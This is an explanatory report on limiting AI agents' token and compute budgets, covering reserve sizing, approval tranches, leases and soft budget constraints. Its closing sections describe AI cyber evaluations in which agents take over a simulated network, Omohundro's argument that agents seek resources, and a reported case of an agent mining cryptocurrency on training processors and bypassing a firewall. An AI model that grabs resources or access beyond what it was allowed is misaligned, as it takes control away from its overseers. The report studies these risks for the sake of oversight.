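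Lending also depends on getting the capacity back. In the Karma test, the system saved a borrower's data to slower storage before another user could overwrite it, and agents on borrowed processors need similar protection. Borrowing fails when everyone is busy at once, for example when every team has to repair its software on the same afternoon because of a newly discovered security flaw.

### How large a reserve should be

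The operator needs a reserve for surges, which is part of the budget kept out of ordinary use. This is different from the reservation that software makes before a single call. The best size for the reserve depends on how much harm a shortage would do and how much an excess would waste.

Let *s* be the cost of being one processor short for an hour in an emergency, and *h* the cost of leaving one idle for an hour. If *F* is the probability that the current reserve covers urgent demand, one more processor has a probability 1 − *F* of preventing a shortage and a probability *F* of sitting idle. Adding it is worthwhile as long as (1 − *F*)*s* is greater than *Fh*. The two are equal when

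*F* = *s*/(*s* + *h*).

With costs of $9 and $1, the operator should hold enough to meet urgent demand 90% of the time. Suppose a log shows the following demand from urgent work:

| Processors needed | Share of hours | Share of hours covered by a reserve this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 30% | 80% |
| 30 | 12% | 92% |
| 40 | 6% | 98% |
| 60 | 2% | 100% |

The smallest reserve that reaches 90% is 30 processors. On average, 13 of them are idle and urgent work is short by 1.2 processors. At $1 an hour for each idle processor and $9 for each missing one, the average cost is $13 + $10.80 = $23.80 an hour.

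The operator can make the reserve cheaper by running preemptible work on it, as Google's Borg did with capacity that its important jobs weren't using. Suppose this work is worth 75 cents per processor-hour, after allowing for progress lost to interruptions. The cost of holding an unneeded processor then falls from $1 to 25 cents, and the formula gives 9/9.25, or about 97%. The operator should now hold 40 processors, a larger reserve than before, at an average cost of $9.15 an hour, which is less than half the earlier cost.

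A reserve of shells offers no such saving, because the army has to replace any that gunners fire in training.

Prepaid tokens are like shells in this respect, because a token used for routine work can't be used in an emergency. Suppose a block of tokens is worth $10 in an emergency and $1 on routine work. If the reserve is one block too small, the owner loses the $9 difference. If it is one block too large and the extra tokens expire, the owner loses $1. The formula gives 90% again, but the owner can't lower the cost by lending the tokens out.

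The owner can shrink a token reserve as its expiry date approaches, gradually releasing tokens to routine work. A reserve for a 30-day month has to cover 30 days of possible emergencies on the first day, but only two on the 29th.

The owner can also keep the reserve as money, which doesn't expire, and buy tokens in an emergency, but the provider may have little spare capacity then. Anthropic sells a "Priority Tier" to customers who want more assurance. Classmethod's *I've summarized the concept of Claude API rate limits and spend limits* explains that the customer commits to a period, a model and a number of input and output tokens per minute, and its requests then get priority. The owner can run routine agents on this capacity and stop them when urgent work arrives.

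Like a limit based on past runs, the formula is only as reliable as its log, and a few months of data may not include a bad emergency. It also treats each missing processor as equally harmful, but a repair that needs 40 processors to finish in time may be worthless with 39. When one event is likely to make many agents start work at once, the operator should size the reserve for that event, even if the formula gives a smaller reserve.

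### Token use in the war with Iran

The Pentagon's use of AI during its 38-day air war against Iran in 2026 shows how far a surge can exceed ordinary demand. Its staff relied heavily on Palantir's planning software, the Maven Smart System. A Pentagon spokesperson said that usage reached about 20 billion tokens a day "at one point" (Breaking Defense, *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, 2026).

Other figures from Pentagon officials appear to tell a different story. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a figure of 894 million tokens a day in a conference speech, as reported in DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. A week later, Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that "daily AI data consumption" had risen eightfold. The figures measure different things:

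| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 billion tokens in a day | Use at its reported peak | Breaking Defense |
| Up 4,425% | Peak daily token use | Breaking Defense |
| 894 million tokens a day | Agentic workflows only | DefenseScoop |
| Up eightfold | "Daily AI data consumption", with no definition | Stanley |
| Up fourfold | Number of users | Stanley |
| Up 89% and 38% | Classified and unclassified use of Maven, month to month | Breaking Defense |

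A rise of 4,425% means peak use grew to about 45 times its earlier level. If the 20 billion is the later peak, the earlier one was about 440 million tokens a day. An eightfold rise in "data consumption" doesn't contradict this, because average use may have grown far less than peak use, though the term may not refer to tokens at all. If the 894 million also describes the busiest day, agents used 4% to 5% of the tokens.

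The most common mistake is to treat the peak as a daily average. Breaking Defense's own subheading puts usage at 20 billion tokens a day, and Suhy and a passage from WIRED in Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens* both apply that figure to the whole war. That rate would total 760 billion tokens over 38 days. A rate of 894 million a day would total 34 billion, but that counts only tokens used by agents. None of the published figures gives a reliable total.

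For planning a reserve, the peak matters more than the total. A system built for 20 billion tokens a day would have been about 98% idle on the busiest day before the surge, unless it had other work to do. Prepaid tokens would not have been enough, because a buyer limited to 2 million tokens a minute, the rate in the earlier example, would need almost a week to use 20 billion.

Suhy also compares the wartime figure, a one-day peak for one group of users, with the 100 million tokens that the Army supposedly had for a year. The comparison is weak because the figures cover different periods and different users, and the Army figure is probably wrong. His practical questions are more useful. He asks whether the pool would have room for a crisis, and whether anyone could instantly push routine work aside or the service would slow down for everyone, including the people who needed it most.

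Officials can't determine how large the Pentagon's reserve should be from token counts alone, because the counts don't measure how much harm a shortage would do. Stanley credits the software with cutting the time to coordinate targeting from weeks to hours, but the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what the extra use produced. Officials would need to know how much of the extra use was essential and how much could have waited before they could apply the formula.

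### Proposals for a national reserve

The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a policy organisation, wants the Pentagon to establish a Strategic Compute Reserve. Andreas Theodoropoulos, who presented the idea in August, argues that a war with China would need far more computing than the Pentagon plans for. In peacetime, the government would negotiate access to commercial data centres, then secure and certify them so that they could switch to classified work in a war.

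The proposal is based on a Cold War arrangement that lets the Pentagon call on commercial aircraft in a crisis. Airlines keep flying their planes until then, and data centres could likewise keep serving their customers. The government would pay for certification and for the right to take over capacity, but not for thousands of idle processors. This is preemption on a national scale, so it suits a surge of 45 times ordinary use much better than a dedicated reserve does.

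Other customers lose their computing capacity when the government takes it. Their contracts can provide for compensation, but they can't quickly replace the capacity if other data centres are also full. The government would also need to test how long a data centre takes to switch, because a reserve that took a month to convert would have been unavailable for most of the war with Iran.

OpenAI has called for something closer to a dedicated reserve. In a May letter to congressional leaders, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked for "strategic compute", a ready supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff under government control. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve but acknowledged that the two differ. Unlike stored oil, unused processor time is lost and chips go out of date, so a dedicated centre makes sense only if it does useful work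 between emergencies. OpenAI would benefit if the government bought more capacity to run its models.

The Pentagon is planning government-owned data centres. Stanley describes large national centres of more than 100 megawatts, regional ones of more than 10, and movable units of up to 1 megawatt that could work without a network connection. In the meantime, the Pentagon is arranging to use industry's existing capacity. He also says that Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. A reserve in the same building as the ordinary supply would not help after such an attack.

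An older civilian plan, *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), covers in more detail who would get the computing. It was proposed by NITRD, the US government's programme for coordinating computing research, and drew on a group that shared supercomputers during the COVID-19 pandemic. The reserve's goals include access rules approved in advance and a clear organisation for handling requests. Cohen and Patel's *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025) summarises a later exercise in which experts discussed how to use federal computers in two imaginary disasters. Such exercises are useful because two agencies may both have an emergency and need the same machines.

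### Who may release a reserve

Suhy's surge reserve is an allocation that is unavailable for routine use and can be used only under defined conditions. He doesn't specify those conditions, which are the hardest part to get right.

The defence that Chen and colleagues built against token-wasting attacks already includes a small reserve system. When a subtask uses up its budget, behaves abnormally or hits certain temporary faults, the controlling program stops the subtask's ordinary token use and decides whether it qualifies for recovery. The agent can't make this decision or change the rules. Recovery tokens come from a single pool for the whole run, which is never refilled.

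Suppose the ten subtasks in a run share a recovery pool of 20,000 tokens. An attacker who disrupts all ten can waste at most 20,000 extra tokens, compared with 200,000 if each subtask had its own pool of that size. However, the first few subtasks may use up the shared pool and leave nothing for the rest.

A company can apply the same principle by not letting the team that wants reserve capacity decide whether to release it. A team with a deadline today will nearly always think a release is justified, because the emergency the reserve is for may never happen. Someone who would have to answer for a shortage in an emergency, such as the head of operations, should make the decision. An agent should not be able to release any of the reserve by calling its own task urgent.

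The condition for releasing reserved processors should be an event that other people can check, such as a declared outage or a confirmed security breach, rather than "high-priority work". A workable rule might let the manager on duty release 20 of the 40 reserved processors for four hours during a declared outage, and require the head of operations to approve any more. The manager can then act immediately, even in the middle of the night, and the processors return to the reserve after four hours unless someone extends the release.

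Routine releases gradually use up a reserve, even if each one is small and nobody decides to abolish the reserve. In the worked example, a reserve of 40 processors covers urgent demand in 98% of hours. If a manager lends 10 to a late project and the project keeps them, coverage falls to 92%. A second such loan lowers it to 80%, and a third to 50%.

The Army's empty token pool is an extreme case because accounts that ran out got more tokens automatically, without any official having to weigh a top-up against later needs. If the Army had required separate approval to use the last tenth of the pool, the automatic top-ups would have stopped with that tenth still available.

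Preemptible work can erode a reserve less noticeably. A team may start by running experiments on the spare processors, then use them for a weekly report, then promise the report to a customer. The work still has the lowest priority in the software, but the manager on duty now hesitates to stop it. Regular drills help prevent this. If the operator takes back the whole reserve for an hour every month without warning, teams learn to use it only for work that can be interrupted.

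## Renewing authorisation when the budget runs out

An agent's owner can release its budget in tranches, which are instalments that each need a fresh authorisation. At the end of each tranche, the agent has to stop cleanly, and someone has to decide whether it should continue.

### What should happen at the limit

Suppose an agent is moving customer records from an old database to a new one, in tranches of $10. At the end of a tranche, the agent and the software that runs it should take these steps in order:

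1. Stop new work. They start no further records, searches or sub-agents, but let calls already in progress finish, because the budget has set aside the money for them.
2. Finish or undo anything that they can't leave half done. A customer whose name is in the new database and whose orders are still in the old one is worse off than if the agent had never started.
3. Save the state of the work, including the conversation record, the files and a list of the customers already moved.
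4. Report what the agent has completed and what it cost.
5. Request a stated amount for a stated purpose, such as $6 to move the remaining 3,000 customers.
6. Wait, without holding machines that others could use.

These steps cost money, so they have to begin before the tranche is gone. If the tranche is *B* and winding down costs *w*, it should start when spending reaches *B* − *w*, which is $9 for a $10 tranche with $1 kept back. The report alone can use much of that dollar, since having a model read a 202,000-token record once to summarise it costs about 61 cents at $3 per million tokens without a cache. In Docker's software, an exhausted budget also blocks the model from summarising the conversation, though a summary from ordinary software is still allowed. Ordinary software can also count the records moved and add up the cost, so the model only needs to explain what is left to do.

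The runtime that Zhang built can return an agent to an earlier checkpoint, but this doesn't recall an email or reverse a payment. The saved state should therefore list every outside action, including any whose outcome is unknown. In Zhang's system, an unresolved action can put a long-running task into a "needs attention" state, which stops it from continuing automatically. A person should then find out what happened, such as whether a payment went through, before considering the budget, because a larger budget wouldn't settle that question.

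### When nobody answers

An agent that asks for more money at six in the evening may get no reply until nine the next morning. The owner has to decide in advance whether the agent stops or carries on in the meantime.

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) sets out the case for stopping when authorisation expires, in a study of files shared over a network. A computer that often reads the same file keeps a local copy to avoid asking the server each time. Under a lease, the server promises for a limited time not to let anyone change the file without that computer's consent. With a ten-second lease, the computer can reuse its copy five seconds later without asking, but after ten seconds it has to check again. If the computer has crashed when someone wants to change the file, the server waits until the lease runs out and then makes the change without having to contact it.

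In the Andrew file system, a computer's local copy of a file stayed valid until the server sent notice of a change. If the notice didn't arrive, the server made the change anyway, and the computer could keep using the outdated copy until its next routine check, up to ten minutes later. An agent that runs until someone tells it to stop has a similar weakness, because the stop message may get lost or nobody may send it.

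Renewing a lease takes work, but even a fairly short term avoids most of it. If a computer reads files *R* times a second and the lease lasts *t* seconds, one check covers about 1 + *Rt* reads. In the system Gray and Cheriton measured, *R* was 0.864, so a ten-second lease cut checking to about 10% of the level without leases. By the same formula, a thirty-second lease would cut it to 3.7%. Gray and Cheriton settled on about ten seconds because longer terms reduced checking little further and made everyone wait longer after a crash.

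Their analysis also shows two ways a lease can go wrong. If the holder's clock runs slow, it may keep using an expired lease, so software outside the agent should track time and usage. A holder can also avoid a wait by asking for an extension before the lease runs out, but an idle computer that does this automatically keeps renewing permission it isn't using. Asking early is useful for an agent. If it spends $6.25 an hour and asks when $5 is left, the approver has 48 minutes to answer before the work stops. But the software should reject the request if the agent has done nothing since its last one.

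Stopping by default suits most agents, because a delay usually does less harm than a night of unchecked work. It is wrong for an agent whose absence does harm, such as one that monitors a payment system for faults. The owner can give that agent a small extra budget for its essential task, with everything else switched off. This budget still has to be finite. At 50 cents an hour, $10 would pay for twenty hours of monitoring, which would cover a night but not a holiday.

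### Handing the decision to a separate program

Operating systems make the same choice many times a second. *Scheduling-Context Capabilities* (Lyons, McLeod and colleagues, 2018) describes how seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's processor and memory), limits processor time. A program can run only if it has a scheduling context, which grants it a budget *C* of processor time in every period *T*. A drone's flight control program that needs 2 milliseconds ten times a second could have *C* = 2 ms and *T* = 100 ms, or 2% of the processor's time.

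A program that has used up its budget can't run again until some of the budget returns. The system's designer can attach a handler, a separate program that the kernel notifies when the time runs out. Without a handler, the program resumes as soon as its budget returns, so the budget acts only as a rate limit. A handler can grant a one-off emergency budget, raise the budget permanently, lower the priority of less important programs, suspend or kill the program, or abandon the request and roll back the work. It can do only what its own authority allows, and setting a budget requires a special permission that the designer can withhold from ordinary programs.

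The right response depends on why the program ran out. A background program that has used its share can wait for the next period. One that ran longer than it declared has broken its contract, which may be a reason to suspend it. If a drone's flight control program runs out of time, the drone may be in an emergency, and stopping the program would be the worst response. Among agents, one tidying old files is like the background program, one that has used twice what it estimated is like the program that broke its contract, and one repairing a failed payment system is like flight control.

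Lyons and colleagues tested four of these responses on a shared encryption service. Two programs each asked it to encrypt 4 mebibytes of data, with too little processor time to finish. The service worked in two storage areas, one of which always held a consistent state. In the rollback test, when time ran out, the handler returned the service to that state and reported to the program how much data the service had encrypted. The program could try again once its budget was replenished. An agent's software can roll back in the same way if it saves a consistent state as it goes, and it won't need the agent's cooperation when the budget runs out.

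An agent waiting for an answer should lose its right to spend but keep its record and files intact. The seL4 kernel allows a similar kind of pause. According to its tutorial *MCS Extensions*, taking away a program's scheduling context stops it from running but leaves its state alone, whereas suspending the program cancels any system call in progress, such as a message to another program.

Policy researchers have proposed building a similar lease into AI chips. A chip would carry a licence for a set period or amount of computing, and when that ran out it would stop, or run much more slowly, until it received a new licence with a valid digital signature. A smuggled chip would stop working without anyone having to find it. Such a licence would be a poor check on an individual agent, because the chip has no information about what its computing is for. Whoever controlled the signing key could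 also shut down a great many machines.

### How large a tranche should be

A handler in seL4 is fast enough to make every decision. On the faster of two test machines, even rolling back took about 5 microseconds on average, not counting the time to redo or complete the interrupted work. A person might need two minutes to review an agent's request, so the owner has to ration the approver's time as well as the agent's money.

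If a group of agents spends *S* dollars a day in tranches of *q* dollars, it needs *S*/*q* approvals a day. Forty agents that each use $50 a day spend $2,000. With $5 tranches, they need 400 approvals, which take 13.3 hours at two minutes each, more than one person can do in a working day. With $25 tranches, they need 80 approvals, which take 2.7 hours, but each agent can spend five times as much before anyone reviews it.

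The best size depends on how often agents go wrong and how much harm they do before someone notices. Suppose *f* faults start each day, each at a random point in a tranche. On average, a faulty agent spends half a tranche before the next review. If each misdirected dollar does *h* dollars of harm, counting the dollar itself, and each approval costs *a*, the daily cost is

*Sa*/*q* + *fhq*/2,

which is lowest when *q* = √(2*Sa*/(*fh*)). An approver paid $54 an hour costs $1.80 per approval. With two faults a day, the costs are:

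| Tranche | Approvals a day | Approver's time | Harm if *h* = $1 | Harm if *h* = $9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 400 | $720 | $5 | $45 |
| $20 | 100 | $180 | $20 | $180 |
| $25 | 80 | $144 | $25 | $225 |
| $60 | 33 | $60 | $60 | $540 |

If the only loss is the wasted money, the best tranche is $60, which is more than an agent spends in a day. Reviewing every $5 instead would add $660 in wages to save $55. If every misdirected dollar also causes damage that costs $8 to repair, the best tranche is $20. A company that wants frequent reviews therefore has to justify them by the damage its agents could do rather than the money they could waste. If most of the damage comes from one kind of action, such as changing customers' records, a review after every 500 records would track the risk more closely than one after every $20.

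Tranches can vary in size, so an agent could get $5, then $15, then $30. Forty agents would need 120 approvals a day, which would take four hours, and someone would still look at each agent's work after the first $5. This suits tasks in which a misunderstood instruction shows up early. It helps less with an agent that starts well and drifts later, because the drift happens during the largest tranche.

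### What the approver should see

Docker's stop message lists the limit the run reached, the amount used and the setting to change. From this, the operator can learn how to raise the limit, but not whether the work is worth more money.

To decide whether to renew authorisation, the approver needs the original instruction, evidence of the work completed so far, and its cost according to the provider or gateway. The request should also show how many extensions the agent has already had, how accurate its earlier estimates were, and what state the work will be in if the approver refuses. Sometimes the work is already complete when the budget runs out. Docker's evaluation records list a budget stop separately from the test result, and its sample record includes a run that passed its tests but exceeded its three-cent limit.

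Money already spent shouldn't count in favour of continuing. If a finished task is worth *V* and the agent has a probability *p* of finishing it for a further cost *c*, continuing is worthwhile when *pV* is greater than *c*. Suppose a task is worth $50, and an agent that has spent $25 asks for another $20 with a 70% chance of success. The expected value is $35, so the approver agrees. The agent spends the $20 without finishing and asks for $20 more, this time with a 50% chance of success. The expected value is $25, so the approver should apparently agree again, although the owner will then have paid $65 for a $50 task.

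An approver who considers each request separately can keep approving them for a long time. Correcting the agent's estimates partly addresses this, since the models Lin and colleagues tested usually underestimated what they would still need. If similar tasks have cost one and a half times their estimates, the approver should treat the last request as $30, which fails the test. The owner can also set a ceiling on the whole task at the start, so that the person who approved the earlier tranches can't approve one that would exceed it.

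A rule can settle many requests without a person:

| Request | Who decides |
|---|---|
| First extension, normal total for this type of task, independent tests show progress | A rule can approve it |
| Task cancelled, or the same call has failed many times with the same error | A rule can refuse it |
| Later extension, changed task, or a next step that nobody can undo | A person |
| Total would exceed the ceiling for the task | Someone other than the usual approver |
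| Money or processors from a reserve | Whoever controls the reserve |

If a rule decided 340 of the 400 daily requests for $5, a person would handle the other 60 in two hours. The company could then use small tranches with less staff time than it would need to review every $25 request. Someone should still check a random sample of the rule's approvals, since a faulty rule repeats its mistake every time.

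The automatic approval rules in Zhang's runtime are very narrow. They approve actions, not budgets, and are off by default. They cover only a fixed list of low-risk operations, such as reading a file or comparing two versions of it. Each approval can be used once and soon expires. Software that classifies the content of a request can block the automatic approval or send the request to a person, but it can't approve anything. A company could copy this for budgets by allowing a model to delay a payment but not to approve one.

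An approval can also go out of date. If an agent makes a request on Friday and someone approves it on Monday, the files may have changed over the weekend. When Zhang's runtime resumes an approved action, it checks again that the action, its target and the permissions still match what the person approved.

### How renewal turns into a formality

Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, was at dinner when he saw on his phone that a weekend of coding with an AI agent had cost him $1,000. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reports that Jenkins's account refilled automatically from a card, $1,000 at a time. According to Mint, many of his staff have to ask for approval when they reach spending limits, but Jenkins has no such limits. He attributed some of the spending to the agent's mistakes and to work that drifted from the original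 task.

The sum was small for a company, and Jenkins called it annoying rather than serious. This is also just his account of a single weekend. But the arrangement never required anyone to make a decision, and he found out because he happened to check. An owner who doesn't want a small shortage to stop an agent could allow one automatic top-up of $50 and require approval for the next.

A person who approves everything provides little more protection than the card did. If each tranche is worth *q* and each review has a probability *p* of catching a faulty agent, the agent spends on average half a tranche before the first review and another 1/*p* − 1 tranches before someone catches it, for a total of *q*(1/*p* − 1/2). With $5 tranches, a tired approver who catches the fault in one review out of ten lets the agent spend an average of $47.50. With $25 tranches, a careful approver who catches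 it in eight reviews out of ten lets the agent spend $18.75. Smaller tranches can therefore increase the loss if they make the approver careless.

A company can measure this by occasionally sending its approvers requests that they ought to refuse, such as one from an agent that has repeated the same failed step fifty times. The share they refuse is an estimate of *p*. The company should also be careful with time-saving buttons such as "always allow" in Zhang's runtime, which is convenient for harmless actions but would top up a budget automatically.

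Restarting can also get around a limit. Docker doesn't offer to continue after a budget stop, so an operator who wants a higher limit has to edit the settings. But the budget covers only one session, and the program keeps its count of spending only in memory. The count therefore returns to zero when a new session starts or the server restarts, even if the server reloads the old conversation. A developer with a $5 budget who restarts the server four times can spend $25 on one task without raising the limit.

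The count should therefore be kept per task and stored where it survives a restart. In Zhang's system, an agent copied from a saved checkpoint can't have a larger budget than its parent currently has, so copying an old state doesn't restore money the parent has since spent. Chen and colleagues' defence treats restarts the same way.

The last weakness is relying only on the agent's own report. The models that Lin and colleagues tested usually still called a task feasible well into runs that later failed, so an approver who asks the agent whether it can finish will probably be told that it can. For the database job, the approver should check how many customers are in the new database and the results of a test written by someone other than the agent. The agent's explanation is still useful for things a count can't show, such as why the last 3,000 customers are harder to move than the first 10,000.

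### What happens when people expect more money

Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, says a firm or household has a soft budget constraint when it can spend more than it earns because another institution, typically the state, will pay the difference. This help may come as a subsidy, a tax exemption or an easy loan. The constraint is softer when the spender thinks help is more likely, and Kornai argues that softness makes firms less responsive to prices and less efficient.

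The expectation of a rescue can change behaviour before any rescue happens. Suppose a team gains 30 cents from every extra dollar it spends and believes the company will cover the overspending with probability *π*. An extra dollar then costs the team 1 − *π* dollars on average, so the team expects to come out ahead by overspending if *π* is above 70%. If the company covers the first few overruns without asking why, the team has good reason to raise its estimate of *π*.

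Kornai's later study, *Soft budget constraint*, held that single bailouts don't by themselves produce the syndrome. A company can therefore give an emergency extension to an agent repairing a payment system without weakening budget discipline among its other agents, provided that such extensions don't become routine. Recording the reason for each extension and publishing the share of requests refused would help teams judge their chances accurately.

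Economists disagree about why the rescues happen. Kornai attributed them to paternalism, with higher officials protecting the enterprises under them. *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* argues that the planning system itself gave officials a stronger reason. Planners used material balances, which matched the supply of each good to its planned uses, so they couldn't let an enterprise close merely because it made losses. If ten other agents are waiting for one agent's output, whoever approves its budget is in a similar position, and instructions to refuse more often won't help much. The company would have to arrange the work so that the other ten can manage without that agent's output.

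Budgets that expire cause a different problem, because they can encourage wasteful spending just before the deadline. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that the US federal government's spending on outside suppliers in the last week of the financial year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, or about 8.8% of the annual total. Information technology projects from the end of the year also had substantially lower quality ratings. This suggests that some of the money went on things the agencies would not otherwise have bought, though sensibly keeping money back for emergencies could also produce a late increase in spending.

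Both effects should carry over to the people who run agents, since a team manager with a token allowance has similar incentives to an official with a procurement budget. A team that expects top-ups has less reason to fix a wasteful agent, and a team whose unused tokens are about to expire has a reason to spend them on jobs of little value. Agents can make this rush worse, because a person can start a hundred unnecessary jobs in a few minutes, while an official has to find a supplier for each purchase. Adding unspent money to the team's next budget would weaken the incentive to rush, as would basing the next tranche on the work still to do rather than on how much of the last tranche the team used.

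Agents may behave this way too, but this is conjecture. An agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones can't learn that the owner always approves more, and it loses nothing when a tranche expires. It could still pick up the expectation from a record that includes five earlier approvals, or from training in which requests for more budget always succeeded. The nearest evidence is Wu and colleagues' finding that one model spent more as its budget grew, even when the task didn't need it. But those budgets were fixed, so the results don't show what happens when an agent expects an extension.

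An owner could test whether agents spend more when they expect extensions by giving three groups the same tasks and the same initial budget. The owner would tell one group that extensions are automatic, another that a person will examine each request, and the third that there will be no extensions. The comparison should cover only spending within the initial budget. If the agents told that extensions are automatic used more of it without completing more tasks, the owner would have evidence of a soft budget constraint in the agents themselves.

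## What a budget does and does not prevent

Budgets save money, and there is an argument that they also make agents safer. An agent can do more with more resources, and because resources help with most goals, it may have a reason to gather them whatever its task is. A cap on resources therefore limits what the agent can do before someone reviews its work.

A budget prevents only harm that requires more resources than the cap allows, and newer models can do much more within the same cap than older ones could.

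### How success changes with the token budget

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt at cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. Older models gained less from the extra tokens.

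Trimming a budget does little for safety. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, halving the larger budget would lower success only to about 25%, and getting back to 5% would require a 96% cut.

AISI has also tested agents on longer operations, such as "The Last Ones", a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished it in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens per attempt, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

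The simulated network had no active defenders, and the agents weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on well-defended companies. They do show that a budget can stop an attack early without preventing it. An agent that runs out of tokens after 22 steps hasn't taken over the network, but it has probably broken into parts of it.

With the 50-million-token limit, AISI's average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At those rates, an attempt using 100 million tokens would cost less than $120, so a monthly cap of $1,500, like Uber's, would cover at least twelve. Newer models may cost more per token.

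More tokens don't help equally with every kind of work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the budgets that testers commonly use with much larger ones. These are the average gains across six models:

| Test | Common budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
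| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in the first two rows varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also let the agents submit many answers and counted the best one, which overstates the performance of an agent that can't tell which of its answers is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the agent learned whether each answer was correct, and 9 when it didn't.

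A cap therefore restricts an agent most on long tasks that let it check its work as it goes, such as breaking into a computer, where it can see whether an attempt worked. It restricts the agent much less on tasks where a few thousand tokens are enough for it to do as well as it can.

### When the same result gets cheaper

AISI runs another set of cybersecurity tasks with a fixed cap of 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. Mythos Preview, announced seven months later, completed the six longest tasks on every attempt under the same cap. AISI estimates that each would take an expert at least eight hours.

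In February 2026, before it tested Mythos Preview, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete under this cap was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a cap that limits models to one-hour tasks would allow six-hour tasks a year later. The estimate relies on few long tasks, and experts guessed many of the human completion times instead of measuring them. But even if the trend were much slower, a fixed cap would restrict models less each year.

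If a harmful task needs *c* tokens today and that number halves every *h* months, a cap of *B* tokens stops blocking the task after *h* × log₂(*c*/*B*) months. For example, if the task needs 100 million tokens today, the cap is 10 million and the halving time is six months, the cap blocks the task for about 20 months.

A rule of thumb based on human working time goes out of date in the same way. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. An owner who relied on this would expect a cap of 2.5 million tokens to stop an agent from completing an eight-hour task, but the cap didn't stop Mythos Preview.

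The owner can lower the cap as models improve, because ordinary work should take fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer output tokens per solved task on four of six tests, with no clear change on the other two. Measuring token use again after each model change will often show that a lower cap is enough. A dollar cap also needs checking whenever token prices change, because it buys twice as many tokens if the price halves.

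Budgets are a much better safety measure for agents with small jobs, because a cap that covers a small job can be far below the number of tokens needed to cause the harm the owner fears. The customer-service agents that Chen and colleagues tested used about 180,000 tokens per task. With a cap of 250,000, such an agent would have a four-hundredth of the budget that AISI allowed for the network exercise. A coding agent that legitimately needs 50 million tokens would have half of that budget.

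### Whether agents gather resources

The claim that agents will seek resources comes from Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published 2008), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

Omohundro's example is a robot that only wants to win at chess. It needs computing power to choose its moves. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), which later restated the argument, adds that the robot could use money for chess books and tutors. The robot therefore forms subgoals to get more of both. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that more space, time, energy and matter help with almost all goals. He also predicted that a system would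 treat any barrier to improving itself as a problem to solve.

AISI's results suggest how this could apply to tokens. Suppose a finished task is worth $50 and each doubling of the budget adds five percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth $2.50. At 20 cents per million tokens, going from 10 million to 20 million tokens costs $2 and is worthwhile, but going from 20 million to 40 million costs $4 and is not. An agent that accounts for cost should stop at 20 million, while one that optimizes only for success has a reason to keep doubling.

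A designer could weaken an agent's reason to seek more resources by rewarding it during training for solutions that use few of them. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists, as a rare exception to Omohundro's argument, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. However, an agent trained to keep its measured resource use low could learn to use resources that nobody measures.

An agent with a reason to gather resources won't necessarily act on it. If it expects to be caught and shut down, it may do better by staying within its budget. Current agents also don't consistently seek more resources. When Liu and colleagues allowed 100 searches per question, their agent used about 14. In tests by Wu and colleagues, one model bought unnecessary research as its budget grew, while another rarely bought research even when it needed it.

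### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

The best-known case of an agent taking computing power occurred while a team connected with the Chinese company Alibaba was training ROME, a model for agents, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that earn a reward. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's report, says that the agent used some of the processors assigned to training to mine cryptocurrency. The agent also connected to an outside computer in a way that could bypass the firewall.

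Nobody had asked the agent to do any of this, and its tasks didn't require it. The team learned of it early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. They first treated it as an ordinary security problem, such as a break-in or a misconfiguration. But the traffic kept returning at irregular intervals, and the team found that its timing matched training episodes in which the agent was running code. They could see in the logs that the agent had started the actions itself.

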